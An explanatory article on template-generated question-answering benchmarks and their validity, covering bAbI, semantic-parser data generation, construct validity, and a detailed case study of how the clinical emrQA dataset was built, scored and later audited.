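# Template-generated question-answering benchmarks and their validity

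## What a template-generated benchmark is

A template-generated benchmark is a question-answering test whose questions come from a computer program instead of a person. In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. To make one from templates, the builder writes sentences with gaps, such as "Who wrote {book}?". A program fills the gaps from data that someone has already labelled and takes the correct answers from the same data. Researchers have built such benchmarks from hospital notes, photographs, general-knowledge databases and school mathematics problems.

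Generating a benchmark from templates takes little work, and the answer key looks certain to be correct. But a high score may not show that a system has the ability the benchmark is meant to test, as a very small example can illustrate.

### Twelve questions from four books

| Book | Author |
|---|---|
| Emma | Jane Austen |
| Dracula | Bram Stoker |
| The Double | Fyodor Dostoevsky |
| Good Omens | Terry Pratchett |

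This table serves as the source annotations, the existing labelled data that supplies both the benchmark's questions and its answers. The builder first collects questions that people ask. Suppose a librarian has noted down "Who wrote Emma?", "Who is the author of Dracula?" and "Whose novel is Good Omens?". The builder replaces each title with a slot, a gap that a name or number will fill, to get three question templates: "Who wrote {book}?", "Who is the author of {book}?" and "Whose novel is {book}?".

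Next, the builder gives each template a logical form, which is a formal expression of a question's meaning that a program can match to data or execute. All three templates have the same meaning, so they all get author(x, book), which means "find the x who is the author of this book". Templates that share a logical form make up a paraphrase class.

The program then puts each title in the table into the slot of each template and its logical form. For example, it pairs "Who is the author of Dracula?" with author(x, Dracula). Running that expression against the table returns Bram Stoker, which becomes the gold answer (the one the benchmark counts as correct) without anyone having to read the finished question.

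Four titles and three templates give twelve questions, but they are all of one type and the table holds only four facts. A system that knows three of the four authors and handles every wording scores nine out of twelve. The twelve results measure its knowledge of authors about as well as four would have. A fourth wording would raise the count to sixteen without adding a fact. Extra wordings can test consistency, though, since a system that answers "Who wrote Emma?" ought to answer "Whose novel is Emma?" as well.

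The repetition also matters when a builder divides the questions into a training set and a test set. In an instance split, the same template can appear in both sets with different fillers, so a system might train on "Who wrote Emma?" and be tested on "Who wrote Dracula?". In a paraphrase split, the test templates do not appear in training, though their logical forms may. A system trained only on "Who wrote" must then interpret "Whose novel is".

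### How the questions go wrong

Suppose the table came from a library catalogue, which files titles under their first important word. The third row then reads "Double, The", and the program produces "Who wrote Double, The?". Most readers can still work out what that means. To prevent worse errors, builders give each slot a type, which keeps out fillers that make no sense. *MK-SQuIT* (2020), a program that generates questions from templates, treats "narrative location" as a relation that accepts a television series and returns a place. A type check would still accept "Double, The", since it is a book.

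The question about The Double is still ambiguous after its grammar is fixed. José Saramago also wrote a novel published in English under that title, so "Who wrote The Double?" has two right answers, but the benchmark accepts only one. The question about Good Omens is clear, but the table is incomplete. It lists Terry Pratchett and omits his coauthor, Neil Gaiman, so the benchmark marks "Neil Gaiman" wrong even though the answer is true. A program that sees only the table cannot detect either problem.

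Readers also ask librarians when Dracula came out or what else Jane Austen wrote, but the benchmark has no template for either question. A benchmark's coverage is the share of the questions people ask, by type and wording, that it contains. Adding ten thousand more books would not improve coverage here, because every new question would still ask who wrote something.

Finally, the catalogue might list one edition as "Bram Stoker's Dracula". The program then generates the question "Who wrote Bram Stoker's Dracula?", and a system can copy the answer from the question. This is a shortcut, a way to reach the gold answer without using the ability being tested. Shortcuts usually rely on artefacts, which are regularities in the questions or answers that come from how the benchmark was made rather than from the task. For example, if half the books in a larger table were by Austen, a system that always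 answered "Jane Austen" would be right half the time. To look for artefacts, researchers run a blind baseline, a model that is given the question but not the document or image it is about. If the blind model does nearly as well as the full one, answering the questions required little use of the document or image.

### Why people build them anyway

Writing questions by hand means paying someone to think of each question and find its answer. With templates, people write a few dozen sentence patterns, and the number of questions then depends on the size of the data.

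*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates a fictional world of people with families, friends, jobs and hobbies, writes a short article about each person, and produces questions such as "Who is the friend of David?". The same grammar rules produce the question template and the matching database query. The query returns everyone who fits, so the answer key lists every correct answer when a question has several. Generating a world of 100,000 people and its questions takes under six minutes on ordinary processors.

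Designers can adjust the difficulty by nesting the rules, which produces questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the brother of David?" Because the articles state only immediate family ties, "nephew" takes two steps of reasoning and "second cousin" takes five. Gong and colleagues point out that if a system gives Mozart's date of birth correctly, nobody can tell whether it deduced, retrieved or recalled the date. An invented world rules out recall, because a system cannot have memorized facts about a newly generated David.

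Privacy is another reason to use templates, and it matters most in medicine. For *emrQA*, the fullest example of the method, Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues (2018) generated questions about patient records from annotations that experts had already made.

### bAbI and the rewriting of generated questions

Two projects from 2015 set much of the pattern. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015), from Facebook, introduced bAbI, a set of twenty small tasks meant to show which skills a system lacked. The tasks come from a simulation like an old text adventure game, in which characters walk between rooms and pick things up. The simulation tracks where everything is, so the program can turn events into sentences, generate questions about the state of the world and look up the answers. Given "John is in the playground" and "John picked up the football", a system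 must answer "Where is the football?" Other tasks isolate counting, negation, pronouns or relative size.

With 1,000 training questions per task, the best model in the 2015 experiments scored at least 95%, the pass mark, on sixteen of the twenty tasks. The tasks used a vocabulary of about 150 words, and Weston and colleagues warned that they were "not a substitute for real data".

Later researchers found that the tasks were easier than they looked. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained a model on scrambled versions of bAbI. On the size task, which has questions like "Will the box fit in the suitcase?", the model scored 93% with the right story and 91% with a random one, presumably because the same few objects kept much the same order of size from story to story. When given the right story and a random question, the model still scored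 above 50% on fourteen of the twenty tasks.

By 2021, models were getting more than 99% on the original bAbI questions. Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021), in *Dyna-bAbI*, then generated new questions that combined skills bAbI had tested separately, such as following an object through a story that also uses pronouns. Accuracy fell by 30 to 50% for general language models and by 50 to 80% for models developed specially for bAbI. More varied training data helped, but accuracy on the complex combinations stayed below 70%. These models are old, so their exact scores matter less now than the finding that a system could score near-perfectly on bAbI without being able to combine the skills it tested. Researchers still use the tasks. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) includes them, with a note that their small vocabulary and few characters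 may limit how far results generalise.

The other 2015 project was designed more to produce training data than to serve as a test. A semantic parser is a program that translates a question into a logical form, and building one normally takes a stock of real questions, which a new database with no users doesn't have. In *Building a Semantic Parser Overnight*, Wang, Berant and Liang (2015) therefore used a grammar to generate logical forms together with stilted English, such as "author of article 1", which paid online workers rewrote as "who wrote article 1". For each subject area, the builder spent about half an hour on a word list and the workers spent about five hours rewriting. Seven areas yielded 12,602 examples. In a sample that Wang and colleagues checked by hand, 17% of the rewrites were inaccurate. For example, one worker changed a three-star restaurant to a hotel.

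The researchers argued for the method partly on the basis of coverage. Sets of collected questions have undocumented gaps. For example, WebQuestions, a well-known set, contains no question with a numeric answer. A grammar defines exactly which questions it can generate, which is an advantage, but those questions can still be a poor match for what people want to know. When the researchers invited workers to ask a calendar anything they liked, the grammar could express only 52% of the questions. It could not express "What time is my next meeting?" because it lacked relative time. The calendar parser had scored 74.4% on rewritten test questions, but it scored 46.3% on the freely asked questions that the grammar could express.

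That second drop, on questions the grammar could express, suggests that wording matters as well as type. Herzig and Berant (2019), in *Don't paraphrase, detect! Rapid and Effective Data Collection for Semantic Parsing*, separated the two by repeating the procedure for geography and scientific publications, which had real questions for comparison. The generated data had a different mix of question types. For example, 55% of the generated geography questions involved negation ("state with no rivers"), compared with 1% of the real ones. At a practical depth of nesting, the generated logical forms covered 77% of the real geography questions and 64% of those about publications. A parser trained on the generated geography data answered 79% of the covered questions correctly, but only 11% of the rest.

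To isolate the effect of wording, Herzig and Berant took the logical forms of the real questions and had graduate students rewrite the stilted versions. This alone lowered accuracy by about 9 points. People tend to stay close to a sentence when they rewrite it, so they produce "What river that traverses California has the largest length?" where a user would ask for the longest river in California. By 2019 the approach had spread to dialogue systems and to questions about images.

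### Construct validity

Psychologists studied these problems long before computer scientists did. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of a score's meaning, not of the test itself, so one test can support some conclusions and not others. Our twelve questions may be a fair test of whether a system knows who wrote four books, but they are a very poor test of literary knowledge.

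Messick named two major threats to validity. One is construct underrepresentation, in which a test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. Missing templates cause this problem, which is also common in benchmarks that don't use templates. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for searching the contents of benchmarks, gives the example of a "poetry" benchmark that may never ask for a haiku.

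The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, where something besides the ability being tested affects the score. It can lower scores, as when a test of subject knowledge requires so much reading that poor readers fail it. "Who wrote Double, The?" might do that to a system that is easily confused by odd syntax. A gold answer that omits Neil Gaiman also lowers the score of a system that gives a correct answer missing from the table. Construct-irrelevant variance can also raise scores, through stray clues or material that the test-taker already knows well. "Who wrote Bram Stoker's Dracula?" contains a stray clue because it names the author.

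Builders of language-model benchmarks only sometimes check for all this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% offered any evidence of validity. It also found that 47.5% used synthetic examples to make the set larger, which risks enlarging a sample that was already unrepresentative. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even these methods need care with template sets, because a margin of error computed over twelve questions will be too small if the questions test only four facts.

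An external test of a benchmark's validity is whether it ranks models in the same order as other benchmarks for the same ability. Tamari and colleagues compared bAbI with SQuAD, a reading test with questions written by people, and found very low agreement. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared model rankings across 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as strongly as benchmarks for the same ability. In some cases a shared design, such as task structure or scoring format, predicted agreement better than a shared subject. Model rankings on BBQ, a question-answering test of social bias, were closer to those on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias tests.

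## How emrQA built clinical questions from existing annotations

Doctors often need one fact from a patient's record, such as the dose of a drug or the date of a test, and often cannot find it. A record can hold years of notes full of abbreviations and misspellings, and the patient's diagnoses and drugs change over time. Teaching a system to answer doctors' questions from such notes requires examples, and only people with medical training can write the answers.

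Pampari and colleagues avoided most of that labour by reusing expert labels on hospital notes from i2b2, a series of research challenges that tested programs on tasks such as finding drug names. Their dataset, emrQA (EMR stands for electronic medical record), has 455,837 question-answer pairs on 2,425 notes.

### Where the questions came from

emrQA took the wording of its questions from people in medicine. Physicians at the US Veterans Administration supplied 976 questions that they often want to answer from a patient's record, and 15 more came from a 1994 observational study. The other 5,696 came from an IBM project described in *Annotating Electronic Medical Records for Question Answering* (Raghavan, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2018). For that project, eleven medical students wrote questions about 71 patient records over 11 months, imagining that they were about to see each patient.

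The students worked from a summary screen or a single recent note, and were not allowed to read the whole record first. This restriction prevented most of the questions that a system could answer by matching words. Someone who has just read "the most recent colonoscopy was done in 2005" is likely to ask "When was the most recent colonoscopy done?", which repeats the record's wording.

The sources overlap, though, because the students had a list of the question types in the Veterans Administration set. They also had ten standard questions drawn from its common topics, such as "When was the last colonoscopy?", which they asked of every record. Of the 2,492 student questions that the IBM researchers analysed, 475 were standard ones. The students also had to write complete sentences, while a busy doctor might just type "last colonoscopy". The students found answers to 1,747 of their questions,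 but emrQA took only the questions.

To make templates, Pampari and colleagues ran the questions through MetaMap, a program that recognises medical terms, and replaced each term with a slot. For example, "What is the dosage of insulin?" became "What is the dosage of |medication|?" This gave about 2,000 rough templates, which experts corrected and reduced to 680. The slots have five types: problem, test, treatment, medication and mode (how a patient takes a drug).

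The researchers deliberately kept the physicians' usage errors. Some templates say "pt" for "patient", and some say "his" or "her", so a question about "her current dose" can be paired with a man's record. Correcting these errors would have made the questions tidier but less like what doctors type. The most common topics were test results (11% of templates), medications for a problem (9%) and whether the patient has a problem (8%).

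### The logical forms

A physician then gave each of the 680 templates a logical form. There were 94 different forms, or about seven templates to a form.

The forms describe a record as a set of events. A MedicationEvent has attributes such as dosage, start date and route, and a LabEvent has a date and a result. Other events cover conditions, symptoms, procedures, vital signs, smoking and family history. An x marks whatever the question asks for, so "What is the dosage of |medication|?" becomes:

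`MedicationEvent(|medication|)[dosage=x]`

Relations connect events. "What does the patient take |medication| for?" asks for a condition or symptom that the drug treats:

`MedicationEvent(|medication|) given {ConditionEvent(x) OR SymptomEvent(x)}`

In compact notation, the grammar is:

```
form     → event  |  form relation form
relation → AND  |  OR  |  a medical relation
event    → Name(argument)[attribute, attribute, ...]
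```

A logical form can contain other logical forms, so the grammar can build questions of any depth. Relations between medical events include "given", "reveals" and "causes". Operators can restrict an attribute by sorting values, comparing them or checking whether one is missing. For example, a question about abnormally high lab results uses the condition `(result=x)>lab.refhigh`. Here `lab.refhigh` is the top of the healthy range, which has to come from a medical reference outside the record. About a quarter of the templates use an operator, and 47% contain at least one relation between events.

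An earlier project's logical forms kept more of a question's meaning than emrQA's. In *Annotating Logical Forms for EHR Questions*, Roberts and Demner-Fushman wrote forms for 468 questions about patients in a more mathematical notation. Their form for "What is her blood pressure?" specifies the latest reading and limits the search to the present visit. The dosage form above doesn't refer to time, although emrQA's grammar could have expressed a time reference.

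The extra detail made agreement harder. Two experts annotated every question independently, and their complete logical forms matched for only 42% of questions. They agreed much more often on the separate parts, but less often on when to ask for the latest value and which period a question implied. Pampari and colleagues give no comparable agreement figure for emrQA's 94 logical forms, so it is hard to say how often a second physician would have grouped the templates differently.

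### From template to evidence line

The medication annotations show how a template becomes a question. *A cascade of classifiers for extracting medication information from discharge summaries* (Halgrim, Xia and colleagues, 2011) gives an example of the format. Each entry lists a drug's name, dosage, mode, frequency, duration and reason, with the line and word positions of each. For a line that begins "Flomax ( Tamsulosin ) 0.4 mg", the entry records the dosage as "0.4 mg", at words 4 and 5 of line 65. Any detail the note doesn't mention is marked "nm".

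Pampari and colleagues illustrate the rest with a note that contains the words "nitroglycerin 40 mg daily, evening":

1. The program finds the entry that pairs the drug nitroglycerin with the dosage 40 mg.
2. It puts the drug's name into the template, which gives "What is the dosage of Nitroglycerin?"
3. It puts the same name into the logical form, which gives `MedicationEvent(Nitroglycerin)[dosage=x]`.
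4. Since x stands for the dosage, it reads "40 mg" from the entry.
5. It fetches the line of the note where the annotation sits and stores that line as the evidence.

These steps work only if the annotation exists. In another note that Halgrim and colleagues print, a patient takes nitroglycerin for chest discomfort and the entry has "nm" for the dosage, so the program has no dosage to return. Missing dosages are common. The 251 discharge summaries in the challenge's final test set have 8,936 medication entries but only 4,387 marked dosages.

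emrQA treats the whole evidence line as the answer, and supplies the specific word or phrase as well where there is one. Pampari and colleagues reasoned that doctors need the context. "Is the patient's hypertension controlled?" has no lasting yes or no, because the condition changes during treatment, so the benchmark returns lines such as "Hypertension-borderline today" from different points in the record. A third of the questions have more than one evidence line, and one has 61.

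According to the emrQA code repository, the program splits notes at each line break in the text file, so a line isn't always a full sentence. In the chest-discomfort note, one line ends "He took a sublingual" and the next begins "Nitroglycerin without relief", so a reader can't learn from either line alone that the patient took nitroglycerin under the tongue. The developers tried software that splits text into sentences, but it did even worse on such ungrammatical notes.

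The other annotation sets needed different handling:

- **Relations.** These annotations link problems, tests and treatments. A companion set marks which phrases refer to the same thing, so the program can gather answers from several places in a note.
- **Heart disease.** Each patient has four or five dated notes, which Pampari and colleagues used for questions about time and quantity, such as a request for any LDL cholesterol result above 100 in the last six years.
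- **Smoking and obesity.** The experts had only sorted whole notes into classes, so a system has to choose a class and there is no evidence line to find.

emrQA leaves out some correct answers, partly because the medication set has no annotations showing which phrases refer to the same thing. Pampari and colleagues found that 6% of questions had possible answers that the benchmark did not list.

### Checking the grammar

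Annotators had often marked loose phrases as medical problems, such as "her disease" or "her dominant CAD" (coronary artery disease), so the program removes generic words before it fills a template slot. It sometimes removes too much. For example, "coronary artery disease" becomes "coronary artery", and a template for questions about whether the patient has a history of some problem then produces a question about a history of coronary artery.

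The researchers checked 500 randomly chosen questions for grammatical errors and found them in fewer than 5%, mostly wrong articles and badly phrased medical terms. Some errors occur because a template's wording is fixed before its slots are filled. For example, the sample question on the dataset's web page, *A Clinical Question Answering Dataset*, is "How was the patient's extensive liver metastases diagnosed?", which should use "were".

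The 5% figure covers only grammar. A grammatical question may still be one that no doctor would ask, and its answer may still be wrong, a problem that later researchers examined in detail. *emrKBQA* (Raghavan, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), which shares some authors with the original paper, describes the slot-filling in emrQA as indiscriminate. It reuses many of emrQA's templates for questions answered from hospital database tables. A medical expert helped restrict which drugs and diagnoses could fill a slot, but the paper still reports that some of the finished questions were unlikely to be asked in practice.

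### What counts as a paraphrase

emrQA counts two templates as paraphrases if they share a logical form, which is a looser standard than having the same meaning. Pampari and colleagues illustrate this standard with seven templates about treatment. One is "Has the patient ever been treated for a |problem|?" and another is "What treatments for |problem| has this patient tried?" A reader would answer "yes" to the first and "insulin and metformin" to the second. For a third, "How was the |problem| managed?", a reader would likely give a short account.

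These three questions share evidence because the lines that record a patient's treatments show that treatment took place, what it was and how the problem was managed. A system that returns those lines has found what a doctor needs in each case, so grouping the questions makes sense for a benchmark that scores lines. The grouping makes less sense for a system that has to reply in words, because the benchmark doesn't test whether the system can distinguish a question that calls for a yes from one that calls for a list.

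Sometimes the shared answer is wrong for one of the wordings. *Entity-Enriched Neural Models for Clinical Question Answering* (Rawat, Weng and colleagues, 2020) lists six templates that share the logical form for dosage, including "What is the dosage of |medication|?" and "How much |medication| does the patient take per day?" Pampari and colleagues quote the emrQA line "Iron 325 mg p.o. t.i.d." (325 mg by mouth three times a day). The dosage is 325 mg, but the patient takes 975 mg per day. Because the logical form retrieves the dosage attribute, it returns 325 mg for both questions. This is an argument for keeping whole lines, since the line contains everything needed to work out the daily amount.

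The class also mixes "current dose" with "dosage prescribed", which can differ if a doctor has changed the prescription. This is harmless in an ordinary note that mentions the drug once, but it might not be in a record that covers several years.

For emrKBQA, Raghavan and colleagues tightened the rule by counting two templates as paraphrases only if they have the same logical form and ask for the same kind of answer. "What is |test| value?" and "Has |test| been measured before" share a logical form, but they no longer count as paraphrases because the second needs a yes-or-no answer.

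Filling slots only from a patient's own data makes the answer to every yes/no question "yes". If the program asks whether a patient has taken a drug only when it finds that drug in the record, a system can learn to say "yes" without reading the record. To counter this, emrQA also asks about common drugs, tests and problems that might not be in the patient's record.

### How varied the wordings are

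Pampari and colleagues argue that good paraphrases should share few words, and that emrQA's paraphrases do. To support this, they compared the templates in each class with one picked at random from that class, and reported an average BLEU score of 0.74 and an average Jaccard score of 0.72.

The Jaccard score of two sentences is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "What is the dosage of |medication|?" has six words, counting the slot as one, and "What is the current dose of |medication|?" has seven. They share five of eight distinct words, so the score is 5/8, or about 0.63.

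BLEU, originally a metric for judging machine translation, also accounts for word order. It calculates the shares of a sentence's single words and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences that also appear in a reference sentence. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the sentence is shorter than the reference.

Both measures give 1 to identical sentences and 0 to sentences with nothing in common, so a high score means the wordings are alike. The scores of 0.74 and 0.72 are high, though the paper describes them as low and takes them as a sign of diversity. For comparison, "What is the current dose of |medication|?" and "What is the current dose of the patient's |medication|?" differ by just two words and have a BLEU score of only about 0.6.

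The printed examples are much more varied than the averages suggest. The word-level Jaccard score, averaged over all pairs, is about 0.27 for the seven treatment templates and 0.41 for the six dosage templates. Perhaps most of the other classes consist of near copies, or perhaps the researchers' program compared letters instead of words, which would raise both scores. Either way, the reported figures don't support the claim, although the examples do, at least for those two classes. The large standard deviation of the Jaccard scores (0.19) suggests that classes differ a good deal.

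### Which questions have answers

The physicians asked whatever they wanted to know, but the i2b2 experts had labelled only what their challenges required, so the annotations often don't contain the answers. For example, no annotation answers "How much does the patient smoke?" In such cases, the program generates the question and its logical form without an answer. Only 53% of the question types in emrQA have answers. Rawat and colleagues, who trained systems to find answers, put the number of logical forms in the dataset at just 30.

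emrQA is therefore really two collections, one that pairs questions with answers and one that pairs questions with logical forms. They draw on the annotation sets in very different proportions:

| Annotation set | Notes | Question-answer pairs | Question-logical form pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 425 | 141,243 | 1,061,710 |
| Medications | 261 | 255,908 | 198,739 |
| Heart disease | 119 | 30,731 | 36,746 |
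| Obesity | 1,118 | 23,437 | 280 |
| Smoking | 502 | 4,518 | 6 |

The Relations set supplies about 82% of the question-logical form pairs, from fewer than a fifth of the notes. The Medications set supplies the largest share of the question-answer pairs, at 56%. An overall score on either collection therefore mostly reflects one kind of annotation. Test results were the most common topic among the templates, but the number of questions a template produces depends on how many fillers the annotators marked, so the questions doctors asked most often do not necessarily count most toward that score.

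In August 2018 the developers added questions from two more kinds of annotation to emrQA. The number of question-answer pairs rose from 455,837 to 1,957,835, while the number of notes stayed at 2,425. Relations questions rose from 31% of the answered pairs to 68%, so results on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

### Testing on unseen wordings

Pampari and colleagues used the pairs with logical forms to test whether a system could translate a question into its logical form. They split the pairs in two ways, each with about 80% for training and 20% for testing. For the instance split, they filled in the templates and then divided the resulting questions at random. For the paraphrase split, they divided the templates within each class before filling them in.

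The emrQA paper tests three methods for turning a question into a logical form. Two convert the test question back into a template and look for a match among the training templates. One of these accepts only an identical template, and the other takes the most similar one. The third method is a small neural network that generates the logical form word by word. Each figure is the share of logical forms that the method got exactly right.

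| Method | Paraphrase split | Instance split |
|---|---|---|
| Identical template | 0.3% | 31.6% |
| Most similar template | 26.3% | 32.0% |
| Neural network | 22.4% | 42.7% |

The neural network's accuracy fell by nearly half on the paraphrase split, where the wordings were new. It scored almost 11 points higher than similarity matching on the instance split but about 4 points lower on the paraphrase split. Much of what it had learned was evidently tied to particular sentences. Pampari and colleagues also found 20% more errors in the structure of its logical forms on the paraphrase split.

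In the top row, looking for an identical template worked less than a third of the time on the instance split, even though the training data contain nearly all of the templates. This was because the separate program that recognises medical terms often failed to find the filler and so could not recover the template. That step caused 70% of the errors in the two matching methods, so their scores reflect how well the program recognises medical terms more than how hard the wordings are to understand.

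Later researchers also tested on both kinds of split and found smaller drops in accuracy. On emrKBQA in 2021, a neural network that could copy words from the question got 95% of logical forms exactly right on an instance split and 83% on a paraphrase split.

Rawat and colleagues measured how well a model finds answers when questions come from new templates. They gave a language model trained on clinical text the sentence that contained the answer and had it select the answer's words. Its F1 score, which balances the share of selected words that are correct against the share of correct words that are selected, was 82.3 when it had trained on all the templates and 74.8 when the test templates were new. The test questions were the same both times, but removing templates cut the training set from 198,118 to 133,589 examples, so some of the difference may come from having less data.

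Rawat and colleagues raised the score on new wordings to 79.9 by giving their model information about medical terms and training it to predict the logical form along with the answer. Min, Raghavan and Szolovits (2020), in *Advancing Seq2seq with Joint Paraphrase Learning*, trained a model to recognise and produce paraphrases while it learned to write logical forms, and reported a gain of 7% on emrQA. When Raghavan and colleagues tried the same method on emrKBQA, it scored 82%, no better than the ordinary model, possibly because they had not tuned it for the new data.

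*Question Answering for Electronic Health Records* (2023), a review of the field, concluded that models trained on clinical questions had historically done poorly on unseen paraphrases. These models all date from 2021 or earlier and learned the task from the benchmark's training questions. A current general model used without such training has not learned the templates, unless it was exposed to the benchmark elsewhere, so the gap between the two splits mainly applies to systems trained on emrQA. In both splits, the test questions' logical forms also appear in the training data. Withholding combinations within the forms from training is a separate and often harder test, which the CFQ benchmark was designed for.

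### Scoring the answers

Pampari and colleagues tested how well DrQA, then one of the best systems on the reading test SQuAD, could find answers in a clinical note. They trained it on one randomly chosen wording of each question to see how it would do in the worst case. It scored 59.2% on exact match and 60.6 on F1, against 69.5% and 78.8 on SQuAD. They concluded that questions about medical records were harder than SQuAD's.

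Results varied widely with the logical form. DrQA scored 55.3% on questions about when a patient stopped a medication, which need one attribute of one event. It scored 12.6% on questions about which conditions or symptoms a treatment improved, worsened or caused. Scores on questions that involved time or arithmetic were below 16%. An advantage of the method is that every question comes with a logical form, so the researchers could sort the failures by logical form without reading each one.

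The comparison with SQuAD is less secure because the two exact-match scores are calculated differently. On SQuAD, a system has to produce the answer word for word. emrQA's evidence lines are long, so Pampari and colleagues relaxed the rule. If the benchmark has a specific answer to a question, such as "40 mg", a prediction counts as correct when it contains that phrase. If the benchmark has no specific answer, the predicted passage only has to lie within 20 characters of the right one. The researchers also considered the system's ten best predictions instead of one, and averaged the scores over the number of correct answers.

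Some of this is reasonable, since a question with several evidence lines needs several predictions. But as the paper describes it, the check for a specific answer would also accept a line about a different drug with a 40 mg dose, and ten predictions give a system ten chances to find such a line. The researchers say in a footnote that scores under the original definitions were "far less" than those they reported. The gap between DrQA's results on SQuAD and on emrQA would therefore have been wider under the same rules, though that alone can't show whether the questions were hard or the answer key was flawed.

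## What scores on emrQA measured

In *Clinical Reading Comprehension*, Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun (2020) of Ohio State University checked emrQA's answer key by hand. They concentrated on the dataset's two largest parts, which they call Medication and Relation after the annotations behind them. They used the enlarged version of the dataset and dropped answers of more than 20 words, which left 222,957 Medication questions from 80 templates and 904,592 Relation questions from 139 templates, or thousands of questions per template.

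### Grading the gold answers

The researchers drew 50 random question-answer pairs from each part, with no two pairs having the same answer. Two medical experts graded every gold answer from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the answer was perfect, a 3 meant the key information was there but hard to read or buried in irrelevant text, and a 1 meant the answer was wrong or irrelevant. Experts also marked the words in the note that they would have chosen, and the researchers scored emrQA's gold answers against those choices.

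| | Medication | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade (out of 5) | 3.92 | 4.75 |
| Exact match | 26.0% | 92.0% |
| F1 | 74.7 | 95.4 |

In Medication, only 13 of the 50 gold answers matched the expert's answer word for word. The F1 score was much higher, which means that most of the others overlapped with the expert's answer but started or stopped in the wrong place.

The line breaks described earlier caused this. Annotators had marked words, but emrQA took whole lines, and a line in the Medication notes is often only part of a sentence. One question asks whether the patient has ever been on Flagyl, an antibiotic. The right answer is "Clindamycin was changed to Flagyl", but the gold answer omits the first four words and adds that the patient had no fever by discharge. Other breaks do less harm. The answer to "Why has the patient been prescribed hctz?" stops just before the words "controlled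 his BP" but still includes the reason, high blood pressure.

Yue and colleagues tried to repair the answers with sentence-splitting software and their own rules, but found this very difficult, as emrQA's developers had. The Relation answers were mostly complete sentences and needed no repair. The quality of the answer key therefore depended largely on where lines broke in the text files, which is unrelated to medicine or reading.

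The effect on scores was large. The researchers tested DocReader, the reading component of the DrQA system that Pampari and colleagues had used, using the standard SQuAD scoring rules. It got 25.7% exact match on Medication and 86.9% on Relation. Pampari and colleagues had reported 59.2% for emrQA under their more lenient rules. These three scores give very different estimates of how well the same system read clinical notes.

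### What counted as an error

For each part, the researchers took 50 questions that DocReader had failed on exact match and sorted them by the cause of the failure.

| Cause of the mismatch | Medication | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Key information right, but different start or end | 78% | 66% |
| Key information missing | 4% | 0% |
| Ambiguous question | 8% | 4% |
| Wrong gold answer | 2% | 2% |
| Correct answer that the key omits | 2% | 18% |
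| May need medical knowledge | 2% | 2% |
| Other | 4% | 8% |

Yue and colleagues attribute 90% of the mismatches in each part to the dataset, which leaves five of each 50 that were plausibly errors by the reader.

The ambiguous questions arose because a program filled slots without checking whether the result made sense. One of them is "What is the patient's low history?" The gold answer is a line about potassium that "had been low despite repletion", so an annotator had presumably marked "low" as part of a medical problem and the program put it in a slot for problems. DocReader answered with a line that began "Low grade, anemia", which is about as good an answer as such an unclear question allows.

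A wrong gold answer can arise in much the same way. The gold answer to "What is the patient's incisions status?" is "Wash incisions with warm water and gentle soap", which is advice for the patient to follow at home and doesn't give the status of the incisions. DocReader's answer, which advised against putting lotions or powders on the incision, didn't give the status either, and it scored zero for exact match.

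Cleaner source data doesn't fully solve the problem. emrKBQA fills slots from database tables, and Raghavan and colleagues quote one of the resulting questions: "has the patient had a previous unspecified viral hepatitis c without hepatic coma". The slot contains the full title of a diagnosis code. Nothing in the question is false, but a doctor would just ask about hepatitis C.

In 18% of the Relation mismatches, DocReader was right and the answer key was incomplete. Judging by the printed example, this mostly happens when a note mentions a thing twice. For the question "Is there a mention of fluid in the record?", the gold answer is about fluid in the sinuses, while DocReader found fluid around the lungs.

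### The words that questions and answers share

The answer contained the question's key phrase in 96% of the sampled Medication pairs and 100% of the Relation pairs. This happens because the same annotation supplies both the phrase inserted into the question and the line used as the answer. When a question mentions Flagyl, a system can search the note for that name and return the surrounding text, with little understanding of the question.

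The medical students had worked without the full record so that their questions would not repeat its wording. But filling the slots from the record reintroduced that wording, at least for the most important word in the question.

The 96% measures how often the shortcut was available, not how often DocReader took it. A note may mention one drug several times, and a system still has to pick the right mention. An experiment with synonyms gives some indirect evidence about whether DocReader relied on the shortcut. The researchers used UMLS, a large database of medical terms, to replace terms in the Relation test questions with synonyms or abbreviations (for example, "Flagyl" might become "metronidazole"), but left the training questions unchanged. On the 125,338 altered test questions, a version of DocReader with added information from UMLS had an F1 score about 5% higher than the plain version,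 so medical knowledge was useful once the words no longer matched.

Doctors' questions often don't share wording with the part of the note that answers them. Yue and colleagues give the example "Is there a history of mental illness?" The note is likely to name a particular condition, such as depression, without using the words "mental illness". emrQA's method rarely produces questions and answers that differ in this way.

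### How much medical knowledge the questions required

Pampari and colleagues reported that 39% of emrQA's questions require medical or world knowledge. The 2020 analysis found that 2% of errors might come from a lack of such knowledge, and presented the contrast as surprising. The two figures are compatible, though, because the first is a share of questions and the second is a share of errors.

Pampari and colleagues arrived at the 39% figure by taking three random questions from each of 35 notes and labelling the reasoning that connects each question to its answer. One question asks whether the patient has complained of any symptoms of coronary artery disease, and the evidence mentions "substernal chest pressure". A reader has to know that chest pressure can be a symptom of the disease. In the same analysis, only 9.1% of SQuAD questions needed this kind of knowledge.

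The 2% is a share of one system's mismatches, a single question out of 50 in each part. If 39 of every 100 questions required medical knowledge and a system answered all 39 correctly, its share of knowledge errors would be zero, but the 39% figure would still be correct. Yue and colleagues suggest that the system might have learned from its training questions that chest pressure goes with heart disease, or that it might have matched some other word.

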